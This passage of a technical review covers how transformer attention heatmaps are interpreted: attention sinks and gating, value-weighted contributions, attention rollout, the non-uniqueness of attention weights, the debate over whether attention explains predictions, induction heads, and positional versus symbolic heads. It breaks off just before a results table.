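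Experiments by Gu and colleagues provide a rough test of this argument. When they raised weight decay from its usual 0.1 to 0.5, the share of heads with a sink rose from 18% to 41%. Stronger weight decay does seem to encourage sinks, up to the point where it harms the model. But 15% of heads formed a sink with no weight decay, so it can't be the only reason for sinks.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

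If sinks exist because weights must sum to one, they should disappear when that constraint is removed. Gu's team tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. In their small models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled each row to sum to one, the share was 30%. The sinks therefore depend on the constraint, not on the shape of the softmax function.

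The result held in billion-parameter models, where the share fell from 45% to 2.5% and the prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. A model can evidently do without sinks if its heads have another way to output little. This also fits the over-mixing account, since near-zero weights limit mixing as well as a sink does.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and added a gate after it. The gate multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the attending token's vector x_i:

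$$o_i'=\sigma(x_iW_g)\odot o_i$$

When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output, regardless of where its attention weights fall. Qiu's team tested several versions of the gate in models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored in percent.

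| Version | Average gate | First token's share of attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate on each component | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
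| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Weaker versions of the gate are a good test of the switch theory. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and the sink hardly shrinks. A gate on the values depends on the attended token, so it can't turn the head off for one attending token and leave it on for another, and most of the sink remains. The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate that can close for particular attending tokens.

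The gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink in place but still achieves nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink can't explain all of the better scores. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the improvement to the extra flexibility that a gate gives the head's output. The added parameters don't fully explain it, since adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

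The gated and ungated models differed most clearly when Qiu's team extended smaller models to handle texts longer than those in their training. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, they scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5). Sinks may therefore do little harm at the lengths a model has trained on.

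Rizwan and colleagues tried the gate in models of about a million parameters, with inconclusive results. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but it ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates were open most of the time, averaging 0.686 after a short training run, so the heads had hardly learned to switch off.

Changing what the models were trained to do gave a clearer result. One version had to predict the next token at every position, and the other only had to answer a question at the end of the text. The first token's share of attention was 31.6% in the first version and 4.9% in the second. This fits the idea that sinks form when many positions must produce an output and have nothing useful to fetch. But the gap could also come from weaker training, since training on one position gives the model far less to learn from,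 and Gu's team found that poorly trained models have few sinks. Both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, while picking a value from the text at random would get a quarter right.

### Sinks that may carry something

Some researchers think sinks do more than absorb weight. Súkeník and colleagues mention two examples. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) claim that a sink tags later tokens by adding the same vector to each, and that later layers can use this tag, for instance to average over the tagged tokens. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied small transformers that count how often a token occurs, and found that some need a sink.

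The arithmetic of softmax makes the second claim plausible. Suppose a token attends equally to all n copies of itself in a text. The average of n identical values is the same for every n, so the head's output doesn't contain the count. If the token also attends to the start token, with the same logit as for each copy, the start token gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one copy and 1/3 for two. A later layer can then compute n from how much of the start token's value is in the output. The start token's value must be nonzero for tagging, and for this form of counting it must at least differ from the value of the copies.

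Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same start token, its vector is the same every time. This conflicts with a different claim, that sinks carry information about the whole text. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the start token's vector was nearly constant across 500 prompts in two Qwen models that process both images and text. Any information the start token adds to a later token must therefore come from how much attention the later token gives it, as in the counting example.

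Zhu's team then changed the mask in a single layer so that the start token could attend to the whole prompt. After this change, the token's vector was enough to identify which of the 500 prompts it came from with an accuracy of up to 68% in one model and 97% in the other, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Later layers also attended less to the start token. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

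This drop may support the switch theory, since a token with real content is a worse place for unneeded weight. But the change to the mask also alters the start token's key, which may match the queries less well as a result. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 56.2% to 60.9% in Llama and from 77.3% to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL, compared with the same step-by-step prompting without the change. Llama had the larger gain but the smaller drop in attention, so reducing the sink can't be the main cause of the gains. The experiment shows that a sink can carry information about the prompt in a modified model, and that an ordinary start token doesn't.

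Sinks that occur later in a text could hold information about the tokens before them, because the causal mask lets them attend to those tokens. Gu and colleagues note that full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. BERT has no causal mask, so its separators could collect information too, although Clark's team found little sign of it.

Both readings can be true of the same model, and even of the same head at different moments. A sink with a value near zero switches the head off. A sink with a larger but constant value gives every token that attends to it the same update, which may be the tag that Zhang and colleagues describe. The theorem by Súkeník's team covers only the first case, because it assumes the start token's value is zero. Both cases produce the same bright first column on a heatmap, because the attention matrix doesn't include the values.

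## The view that attention weights are the wrong thing to read

Some researchers distrust attention heatmaps altogether, partly because the heatmaps leave out the value vectors. Information from different tokens also mixes as it passes through the layers. In long texts, very different weights can produce the same output. Even if the weights describe a head correctly, the model's prediction may hardly depend on that head.

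### Weights without values

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its weight and its value vector. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector has a length of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value vector has a length of 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, even though the first is nine times as bright on the heatmap.

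Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured contributions in this way. A layer multiplies each value by an output matrix before adding it to the token's vector, so they use the transformed value f(x):

$$y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O,\qquad \text{contribution of } j=\|A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|$$

In BERT, separators that received more attention weight tended to have shorter transformed value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The bright stripes on special tokens therefore mostly represent small contributions, which supports the no-op reading that Clark's team proposed.

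Vector length also carries information that the attention weights lack. In BERT, common words had shorter transformed value vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and vector length), while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). A heatmap of the weights therefore can't show that BERT takes less from common words.

The correction also improved results on a practical task. Kobayashi's team used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with its German counterpart, choosing either the German word with the largest weight or the one with the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

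These results affect vertical stripes much more than diagonals. Among ordinary tokens, weight and length are nearly unrelated, and the lengths within a head typically stay within about 22% of their average. In the head with the most varied lengths, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but such extremes are unusual. A strong diagonal at offset 1 should therefore usually remain after correcting for length. Length isn't a complete measure of contribution either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

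### Mixed tokens and the missing residual connection

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of a token remains at its own position as it passes through BERT. They computed how strongly a small change to each input token x_i affects the vector e_j at position j in a later layer, and divided by the total over all input tokens:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\left\|\partial e_j/\partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k\left\|\partial e_j/\partial x_k\right\|}$$

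A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

But tokens mostly keep their identity through the layers. Brunner's team trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest token in the same text, which was the right one 93% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to keep the word labels on a heatmap, as long as one doesn't assume that a head takes only the labeled word's content.

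The attention matrix also leaves out the residual connection. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi's team included this connection and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the sum. They computed how much of the result comes from other tokens, averaged over all layers of BERT and of RoBERTa, a model with a similar design:

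| What the calculation includes | BERT: share from other tokens (%) | RoBERTa: share from other tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

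A token in BERT keeps 81% of itself in each layer according to the full calculation, but only about 3% according to the main diagonal of the attention matrix. The diagonal gives a lower figure because it counts only what a token takes from itself through attention. Most of what the token keeps comes through the residual connection, whose vectors are much longer than the attention heads' output.

This 81% does not contradict the 30.6% that Brunner's group found after one layer, because the two calculations treat the other tokens differently. Kobayashi's team add up the other tokens' contributions before measuring the length of the sum, so contributions in opposite directions cancel. Brunner's group measure each token's influence separately and then add the lengths. Their figure also includes the feed-forward network and accumulates across layers.

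### Attention rollout as a repair

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input using only the weights. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention matrices of each layer's heads into one matrix W, mixes it equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all layers:

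$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Suppose a model reads "The dog chased a cat", and in each of two layers every token after the first puts all its attention on the previous token. In the second layer's heatmap, "chased" attends only to "dog". Rollout combines the two layers' sharp lines at offset 1 into a band three tokens wide, giving "chased" a share of 0.25 from itself, 0.5 from "dog" and 0.25 from "The".

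Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. For the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores was 0.29 with raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. In the first layer, where little mixing has happened, the correlation with raw weights was 0.69.

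The improvement didn't carry over well to DistilBERT, a larger model than the first but smaller than BERT. In a version trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. The formula's equal split is also inaccurate for BERT, where the full calculation by Kobayashi's team found that other tokens contribute 18.8%, well below 50%. Rollout therefore exaggerates mixing in each layer, and it also leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks.

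Rollout has a further problem in models with causal masks. Abnar and Zuidema warn that it will favour early tokens, because every later token can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023), which adapted rollout to models that generate text, instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches of the input, perhaps also because of the mask. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a narrower claim for the method, treating it as a summary of how attention could spread information, not as a record of how the vectors actually change.

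### Local behaviour and the original input

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) take a middle position in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. They argue that attention weights describe a head's local behaviour, meaning how it combines the vectors it receives, but not which input words contributed to those vectors.

To test this, they applied the gradient method of Brunner's group to single heads. When they traced each head's output back to the vectors entering its layer, the result had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights in 90% of heads. When they traced the output back to the model's input, the correlation fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four.

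BERT's early heads attend mostly to earlier tokens and its later heads mostly to later ones. Tracing the later heads' attention back to the input shows sources spread fairly evenly in both directions, because the tokens they attend to already contain material from the left. The attention weights alone would suggest that these heads collect the context to the right. After tracing, diagonals and stripes mostly fade into irregular patterns, with somewhat more weight near the diagonal. Square blocks stay visible up to the fourth layer, so BERT seems to combine words within each sentence before it mixes the two sentences.

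Pascual and colleagues also found that heads with a stripe on the separator take in context from the whole input, and they think the separator stores this context. This finding can still fit the no-op account, because their method divides each contribution by the total, so the shares add up to one however short the head's output vector is. A separator can hold a broad mixture of the input and still contribute very little of it to the output, as the short vectors in the study by Kobayashi's team suggest.

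### Different weights, same output

If three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When the weights are plotted as rows of an attention matrix, the middle token is the brightest in the first row and the darkest in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist whenever a text is sufficiently longer than the value vectors. Let T be the table of transformed values, with one row for each of n tokens. A head with a row of weights a outputs aT. The rank of T, the number of independent directions among its rows, is at most d_v, the number of components in a value. If n is larger than d_v, some nonzero row ã satisfies

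$$\tilde a\,T=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (a+\tilde a)\,T=a\,T$$

In the example, ã is 0.3 times (1, −2, 1). The rows that satisfy the equation form a space of at least n − d_v dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so for a text of 128 tokens, the weights can change in at least 64 dimensions without affecting the output.

Softmax weights must also sum to one and stay positive. The first condition requires the entries of ã to sum to zero, which removes only one dimension. The second limits how far the weights can move. One can add λã to a row only as long as no weight becomes negative:

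$$\lambda_{\max}=\min_{i:\,\tilde a_i<0}\frac{a_i}{|\tilde a_i|}$$

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so this limit is always positive and some alternative exists. But for a row that puts nearly all its weight on one token, the alternatives may be almost identical to the original, because most changes would push one of the tiny weights below zero.

Such a row can change greatly without changing the output only if the bright token's value is close to a weighted average of the other tokens' values. In the example, the middle token's value of 1 is the average of 0 and 2, so very different weights can give the same output as a weight near 1 on that token. This isn't possible for a weight near 1 on the last token, because no average of 0 and 1 comes close to 2. When values have 64 or 128 components, a value should be close to such an average much less often. The proof is therefore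 a more serious problem for diffuse rows than for a sharp diagonal.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues point out a restriction that Brunner's proof omits. A head's logit matrix has rank at most d_k, the number of components in a key, so an alternative attention matrix is relevant only if the head could produce it from such logits. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner's group thought, but still not guaranteed to be.

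Brunner's group suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. The peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappears. However, some entries become negative, so a row no longer represents a division of attention among tokens.

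The non-uniqueness proof covers only one text at a time, which limits what it implies. If the third value in the example changes from 2 to 3, the two rows give different results, 1.1 and 1.4. Two heads that select tokens by different rules may give the same result on one text by coincidence, but they will normally differ on others. The lines that Cheng's team found across hundreds of unrelated prompts therefore still describe how those heads select their targets.

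### Whether the weights explain a prediction

The best-known dispute is over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer that averages the resulting vectors before the model answers. They argued that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should give a different answer.

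Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of word importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. The rank correlation between the weights and the gradient-based measure was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Changing the weights did change the answer for positive cases in a task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records, probably because a few words decide those cases.

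Part of the mismatch between attention weights and the gradient measure seems to arise because the recurrent network mixes information across words. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also questioned some of the tasks. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score on hockey and baseball posts only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the model hardly needed attention for that task.

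They then trained rival models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked to some extent on all four tasks they kept, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand. To see whether the rival weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores:

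| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task. The rival weights matched them only on the anaemia task, and on both film review tasks they were worse than equal weights. Trained attention thus contains information about which words matter, even though a model can reach the same answers with other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can plausibly explain a prediction, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as the one faithful account of how the model made that prediction.

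### Switching off heads in BERT

Neither side of that dispute tested transformers. Kovaleva and colleagues tested BERT by giving every token in a head the same weight, 1/L for a text of L tokens. This removes the head's pattern but still lets it pass on an average of the values.

Disabling some heads improved the score on every task tested. The gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a sentence similarity test to 1.2 on a paraphrase recognition test. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On two larger tasks, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

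Some of these gains may be due to chance, since RTE is the smallest dataset and there were many heads and layers to choose from. But disabling a random head also helped on average on RTE and the paraphrase task, which can't be explained by picking the best results. A head can evidently have a recognisable pattern without being useful for a given task.

Kovaleva's team searched for heads that link a word such as "agitated" to the person it describes, using only pairs at least two tokens apart to exclude attention to neighbours. Two of the 144 heads stood out for weights that matched this relation, but disabling either one in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any task.

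BERT may still use the relation, because other heads may supply the same information when one is disabled. Disabling one head at a time can't detect this. Guan's team found a much larger effect, but they removed all the diagonal heads at once, and setting heads to zero is also a harsher change than making their attention weights equal.

### Intervention in newer language models

Researchers now tend to accept that a heatmap alone can't establish why a model gave an answer, but they disagree more about which further test is enough. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing language models, describes two main kinds of intervention. Ablation replaces the result of part of the model's computation with zero or an average, while patching replaces it with the result from a different input. If either intervention changes the model's behaviour a lot, that is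 evidence that the part matters.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head ablation the strongest available method for establishing causes. But removing a head removes both its attention pattern and its values, so a drop in performance shows that the head matters but not that an interpretation of its pattern is correct. Replacing only the attention weights, as Kovaleva's team did, tests the pattern more directly.

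*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, illustrates why heatmaps need such tests. Among the hardest cases, average attention weights were nearly the same in failures and successes. The weight on "do not" was 0.006 in both, and the weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The study describes attention as a "routing" signal, which indicates where information may come from but not how the model uses it. However, these weights are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in one important head.

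*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the dispute over explanation to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two sizes of Llama 3.2. Its experiments change the attention weights directly, confirm that 16% to 24% of the attention has moved, and then check whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted. Without that confirmation, unchanged behaviour could mean either that the weights do not affect the answer or that the intervention failed to change them.

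## Whether a line follows the tokens or their positions

A bright line at offset 3 can come from a head that always attends three tokens back, or from one that attends to particular content that happens to be three tokens back. Both heads produce the same heatmap on that text. Researchers can tell them apart by rearranging the text, because the line stays at offset 3 only if it depends on distance.

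### A straight line from matching content

An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, and it can produce a straight line. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit behind it, which needs two heads in different layers. In the text A B C D A B C D, a previous-token head in the earlier layer copies each token's content one place forward, so the vector at the first C also records that B came before it. In the later layer, the query of the second B matches keys that contain "preceded by B", so the induction head attends to the first C and makes C more likely as the next prediction.

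| Attending token | Attends to | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | B (position 2) | 3 |
| B (position 6) | C (position 3) | 3 |
| C (position 7) | D (position 4) | 3 |
| D (position 8) | A (position 5) | 3 |

The offset is the same in every row because the whole block repeats after four tokens. A repeated block of L tokens gives a line at offset L − 1, so a block of six moves the line to offset 5. A previous-token line stays at offset 1. Changing the block length and then removing the repetition separates four kinds of head:

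| Head attends to | Block of four, repeated | Block of six, repeated | Random tokens without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| the previous token | offset 1 | offset 1 | offset 1 |
| the token three places back | offset 3 | offset 3 | offset 3 |
| the earlier copy of the same token | offset 4 | offset 6 | no line |
| the token after the earlier copy | offset 3 | offset 5 | no line |

The last column corresponds to the random-token test by Cheng's team, which most of the strong lines at offset 1 passed.

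Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the circuit depends on information about the previous token. An ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads, because no earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. They changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the token's own key and the key before it. Even one-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

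To find induction heads, Olsson's team use a start token followed by a block of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight that tokens put on the tokens that followed their earlier copies. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well just by attending to words that would plausibly come next in ordinary language. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives a similar reason for using random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used a block of 50 tokens and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98.

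If the repeated blocks all have the same length, a head fixed at the right offset would also score well. A translation head in a 13-billion-parameter Anthropic model is better evidence of matching. It has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on repeated random tokens. When Olsson's team gave the model one sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the words in the earlier versions that came next in meaning. The line ran roughly parallel to the main diagonal but wandered where the languages differed in word order or number of tokens, whereas a fixed offset would have produced a straight line.

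### Moving the content or the position

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, give formal definitions of the two behaviours. Take one attending token i, and let s(x, j) be the logit it gives to a vector x at position j. Let π be any reordering of the positions before i. The head acts positionally on this input if

$$s(x_{\pi(j)},\,j)=s(x_j,\,j)\quad\text{for every } j<i \text{ and every } \pi,$$

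and symbolically if

$$s(x_j,\,\pi(j))=s(x_j,\,j)\quad\text{for every } j<i \text{ and every } \pi.$$

In a positional head, putting different content at position j leaves the logit there unchanged. In a symbolic head, each logit moves with its content. Suppose a text contains "red", "blue" and "green" at positions 1, 2 and 3. The invented logits below include placements that don't occur in the text, and bold marks those that do:

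| Content | Positional head: place 1 | place 2 | place 3 | Symbolic head: place 1 | place 2 | place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | **1** | 4 | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | **4** | 2 | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| green | 1 | 4 | **2** | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Both heads give the logits 1, 4 and 2, so this row of the heatmap looks the same for both until "blue" moves.

A head can meet both definitions at once only if its logits depend on neither content nor place, which makes them all equal. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this for heads that come close to both. Let P be the average squared change in a logit when the content is reordered, and S the average squared change when the positions are reordered. Then

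$$\operatorname{Var}(s_{i1},\ldots,s_{i,i-1})\le P+S.$$

If both changes are small, the logits barely vary, and attention is nearly uniform over the earlier tokens. They call this the exclusion principle.

A text that repeats a single token can't show whether a head is positional or symbolic. If all the keys are identical, every RoPE head acts positionally on that text, because the keys don't differ in content. A head whose logits contain no position term acts symbolically on every text, so when the keys are identical it meets both definitions and attends evenly.

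Absolute position embeddings, as in GPT-2, cause another difficulty because the logit formula has no separate position term. Moving a vector also moves the position stored in it, so all of GPT-2's heads are symbolic under the formal definition, even the previous-token heads. The definition is more informative for RoPE models, where the rotation happens inside the head, although vectors in their later layers can also contain information about position.

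A positional head doesn't always produce a straight line either. Its target can depend on the attending token, as long as it doesn't depend on the content of earlier tokens. If a token "2" attends two places back and a token "5" attends five places back, the head is positional, but its bright entries are scattered over several offsets. A line forms only when tokens attend at the same offset, as happens when their queries are nearly identical to one another and so are their keys.

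### Scores from swapped text

To measure real models, Urrutia's team swap two blocks of text, run the model again and compare the attention from the final token. Let d_a and d_b be the average weights on the two places before the swap, and d′_a and d′_b the averages on the same places afterwards. Each swap contributes two cosine similarities:

$$\text{positional}=\cos\big((d'_a,d'_b),(d_a,d_b)\big),\qquad \text{symbolic}=\cos\big((d'_a,d'_b),(d_b,d_a)\big)$$

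The positional and symbolic scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between places with very different attention weights count more. If two places have average weights of 0.8 and 0.1 and the swap leaves those weights unchanged, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.25. If the swap exchanges the weights, the scores are reversed. The lower score isn't zero because attention weights are never negative.

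The scores only roughly match the definitions. If the weights in this example become 0.5 and 0.5 after the swap, both scores are 0.79, even though the original attention was far from uniform. Cosine similarity also ignores total attention. If the weights fall from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.08 and 0.01, the positional score is still 1, although 90% of that attention has moved elsewhere.

Urrutia's team tested chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and Qwen2-0.5B and 1.5B. Each prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, in sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one of the people. The team treated each sentence as a block and swapped blocks among nine evenly spaced places.

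In Gemma, early-layer heads tended to be positional and late-layer heads symbolic. Heads with a high positional score tended to have a low symbolic score, and vice versa, as the exclusion principle suggests. When the team scored each RoPE frequency separately, slow frequencies were symbolic and moderately fast ones positional. This fits the finding by Cheng's team that fast frequencies contribute most to strong lines near the diagonal.

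The fastest frequencies often scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues attribute to nearly uniform attention. Averaging over blocks may also contribute. A pair with frequency 1 completes a turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one sentence in the prompt, so its peaks and troughs would largely cancel within a block.

The scores are weak evidence about previous-token lines in particular. They use only the final row of the attention matrix, where the previous token is in the question, not in a swapped sentence. A perfect previous-token head puts almost no weight on the swapped sentences, so its scores would describe only that small amount of attention.

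Whether a head looks positional also depends on what is swapped. In A B C D A B, an induction head attends from the last B to C at position 3. If C and D trade places, the text becomes A B D C A B, and the head attends to D, which is now at position 3. The head looks positional because its attention stays at position 3, although it still selects the token that followed B. Under the formal definition, the vector at C would keep its record of the preceding B when it moved, so the head would count as symbolic. Swapping whole sentences partly avoids this problem because the words inside each sentence stay together.

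Changing the text also tests the computation before the head, which can obscure how the head itself works. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a different induction circuit in GPT-2. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position embedding, which a later head uses to attend to the position after the copy. The later head selects by position, but its line moves with the repeated block because the earlier head finds that position by matching tokens.

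### How positional and symbolic heads form

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, followed the two behaviours through training on two artificial tasks. Both tasks require up to four steps, or hops, through a sequence of 17 tokens.

In the number task, the path through the tokens depends on distances. Each number gives how many places to go back, and the answer is the letter where the path ends. In "k m p 2 3 1", the final 1 leads to the 3, and the 3 leads to m. In the letter task, the path depends on matching letters. The tokens are pairs, and the second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. In "C2 F5 DC GD", the final GD leads to DC, and DC leads to C2.

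Each task had its own model with 12 layers and one head per layer, so each layer had only one attention pattern to examine. Both scores started high in every layer because randomly initialised heads attend almost evenly. The scores separated during training, and by the time accuracy peaked the heads had become "pure", with one high score and one low score. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

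The attention patterns suggest how the model solves the number task. In the first layer, the token "3" in "k m p 2 3 1" attends three places back and copies m. The final "1" already attends to the "3", but that position has no letter to copy yet. In the next layer, the position of the "3" contains m, and the final "1" copies it. Each hop needs another positional head. Symbolic heads in the remaining layers preserve the answer.

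The model learned one-hop problems first and then two, three and four hops, as positional heads appeared one after another. In the letter task, it learned all the path lengths at nearly the same time, because every path depends on a symbolic head in the last layer, which was the last required head to form.

The frequencies also differed as expected. In the number model, the first four layers used frequencies that averaged between 0.87 and 1, and the last seven used frequencies around 0.005. In the letter model, every layer after the first averaged 0.012 or less.

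Each task had only one training run, so the link between pure heads and accuracy is a correlation over the course of training. The 2025 study had more direct evidence that each behaviour needs suitable frequencies, from one-layer models with a single head and a single RoPE frequency. Models with a slow frequency failed to fetch tokens by position, and models with a fast frequency failed to fetch them by symbol.

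Some tasks need a single head to be both symbolic and positional. If a symbol occurs twice and the model has to return the later occurrence, a purely symbolic head gives both the same logit, while a purely positional head can't find the symbol. Urrutia and colleagues proved that one head can do this task with two RoPE frequencies, a zero frequency that matches the symbol and a low one that gives the more recent match a higher logit. An induction head that attends most to the latest of several repeats would need a similar combination.

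### Longer inputs

The follow-up study predicts that symbolic heads will handle longer inputs better than positional heads. It bases this on discrepancy, the largest gap a head can produce between its two highest logits on inputs of n tokens. When the gap is small, the head can't clearly pick out one target.

The team first construct a positional head with a single RoPE frequency θ. Each position corresponds to an angle on a circle, so as the text gets longer, two of the angles must come close together. For that head,

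$$\Delta_{\text{positional}}(n)\le\min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\;\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

The limit is 0.077 at 16 tokens and 0.002 at 100. Longer query and key vectors would enlarge the gap, but they would have to keep growing as the text gets longer.

The symbolic construction places the letters of the alphabet around the circle. With m letters, neighbouring letters are 2π/m apart, and RoPE disturbs this spacing by at most nθ:

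$$\Delta_{\text{symbolic}}(n)\le 1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{m}-n\theta\right)$$

With eight letters and a frequency θ of 0.0027, as in one layer of the letter model, this limit falls only from 0.26 at 16 tokens to 0.13 at 100. If θ is zero, it doesn't fall.

To test the prediction, the team added irrelevant tokens at the start of sequences, which left the path and the answer unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy for sequences of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The number model hardly worked beyond the training length. The direction of the results matches the prediction, but the formula doesn't accurately describe the trained model, because with the same eight letters and frequency, the limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens, where the letter model still worked well.

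The team also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three commercial models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

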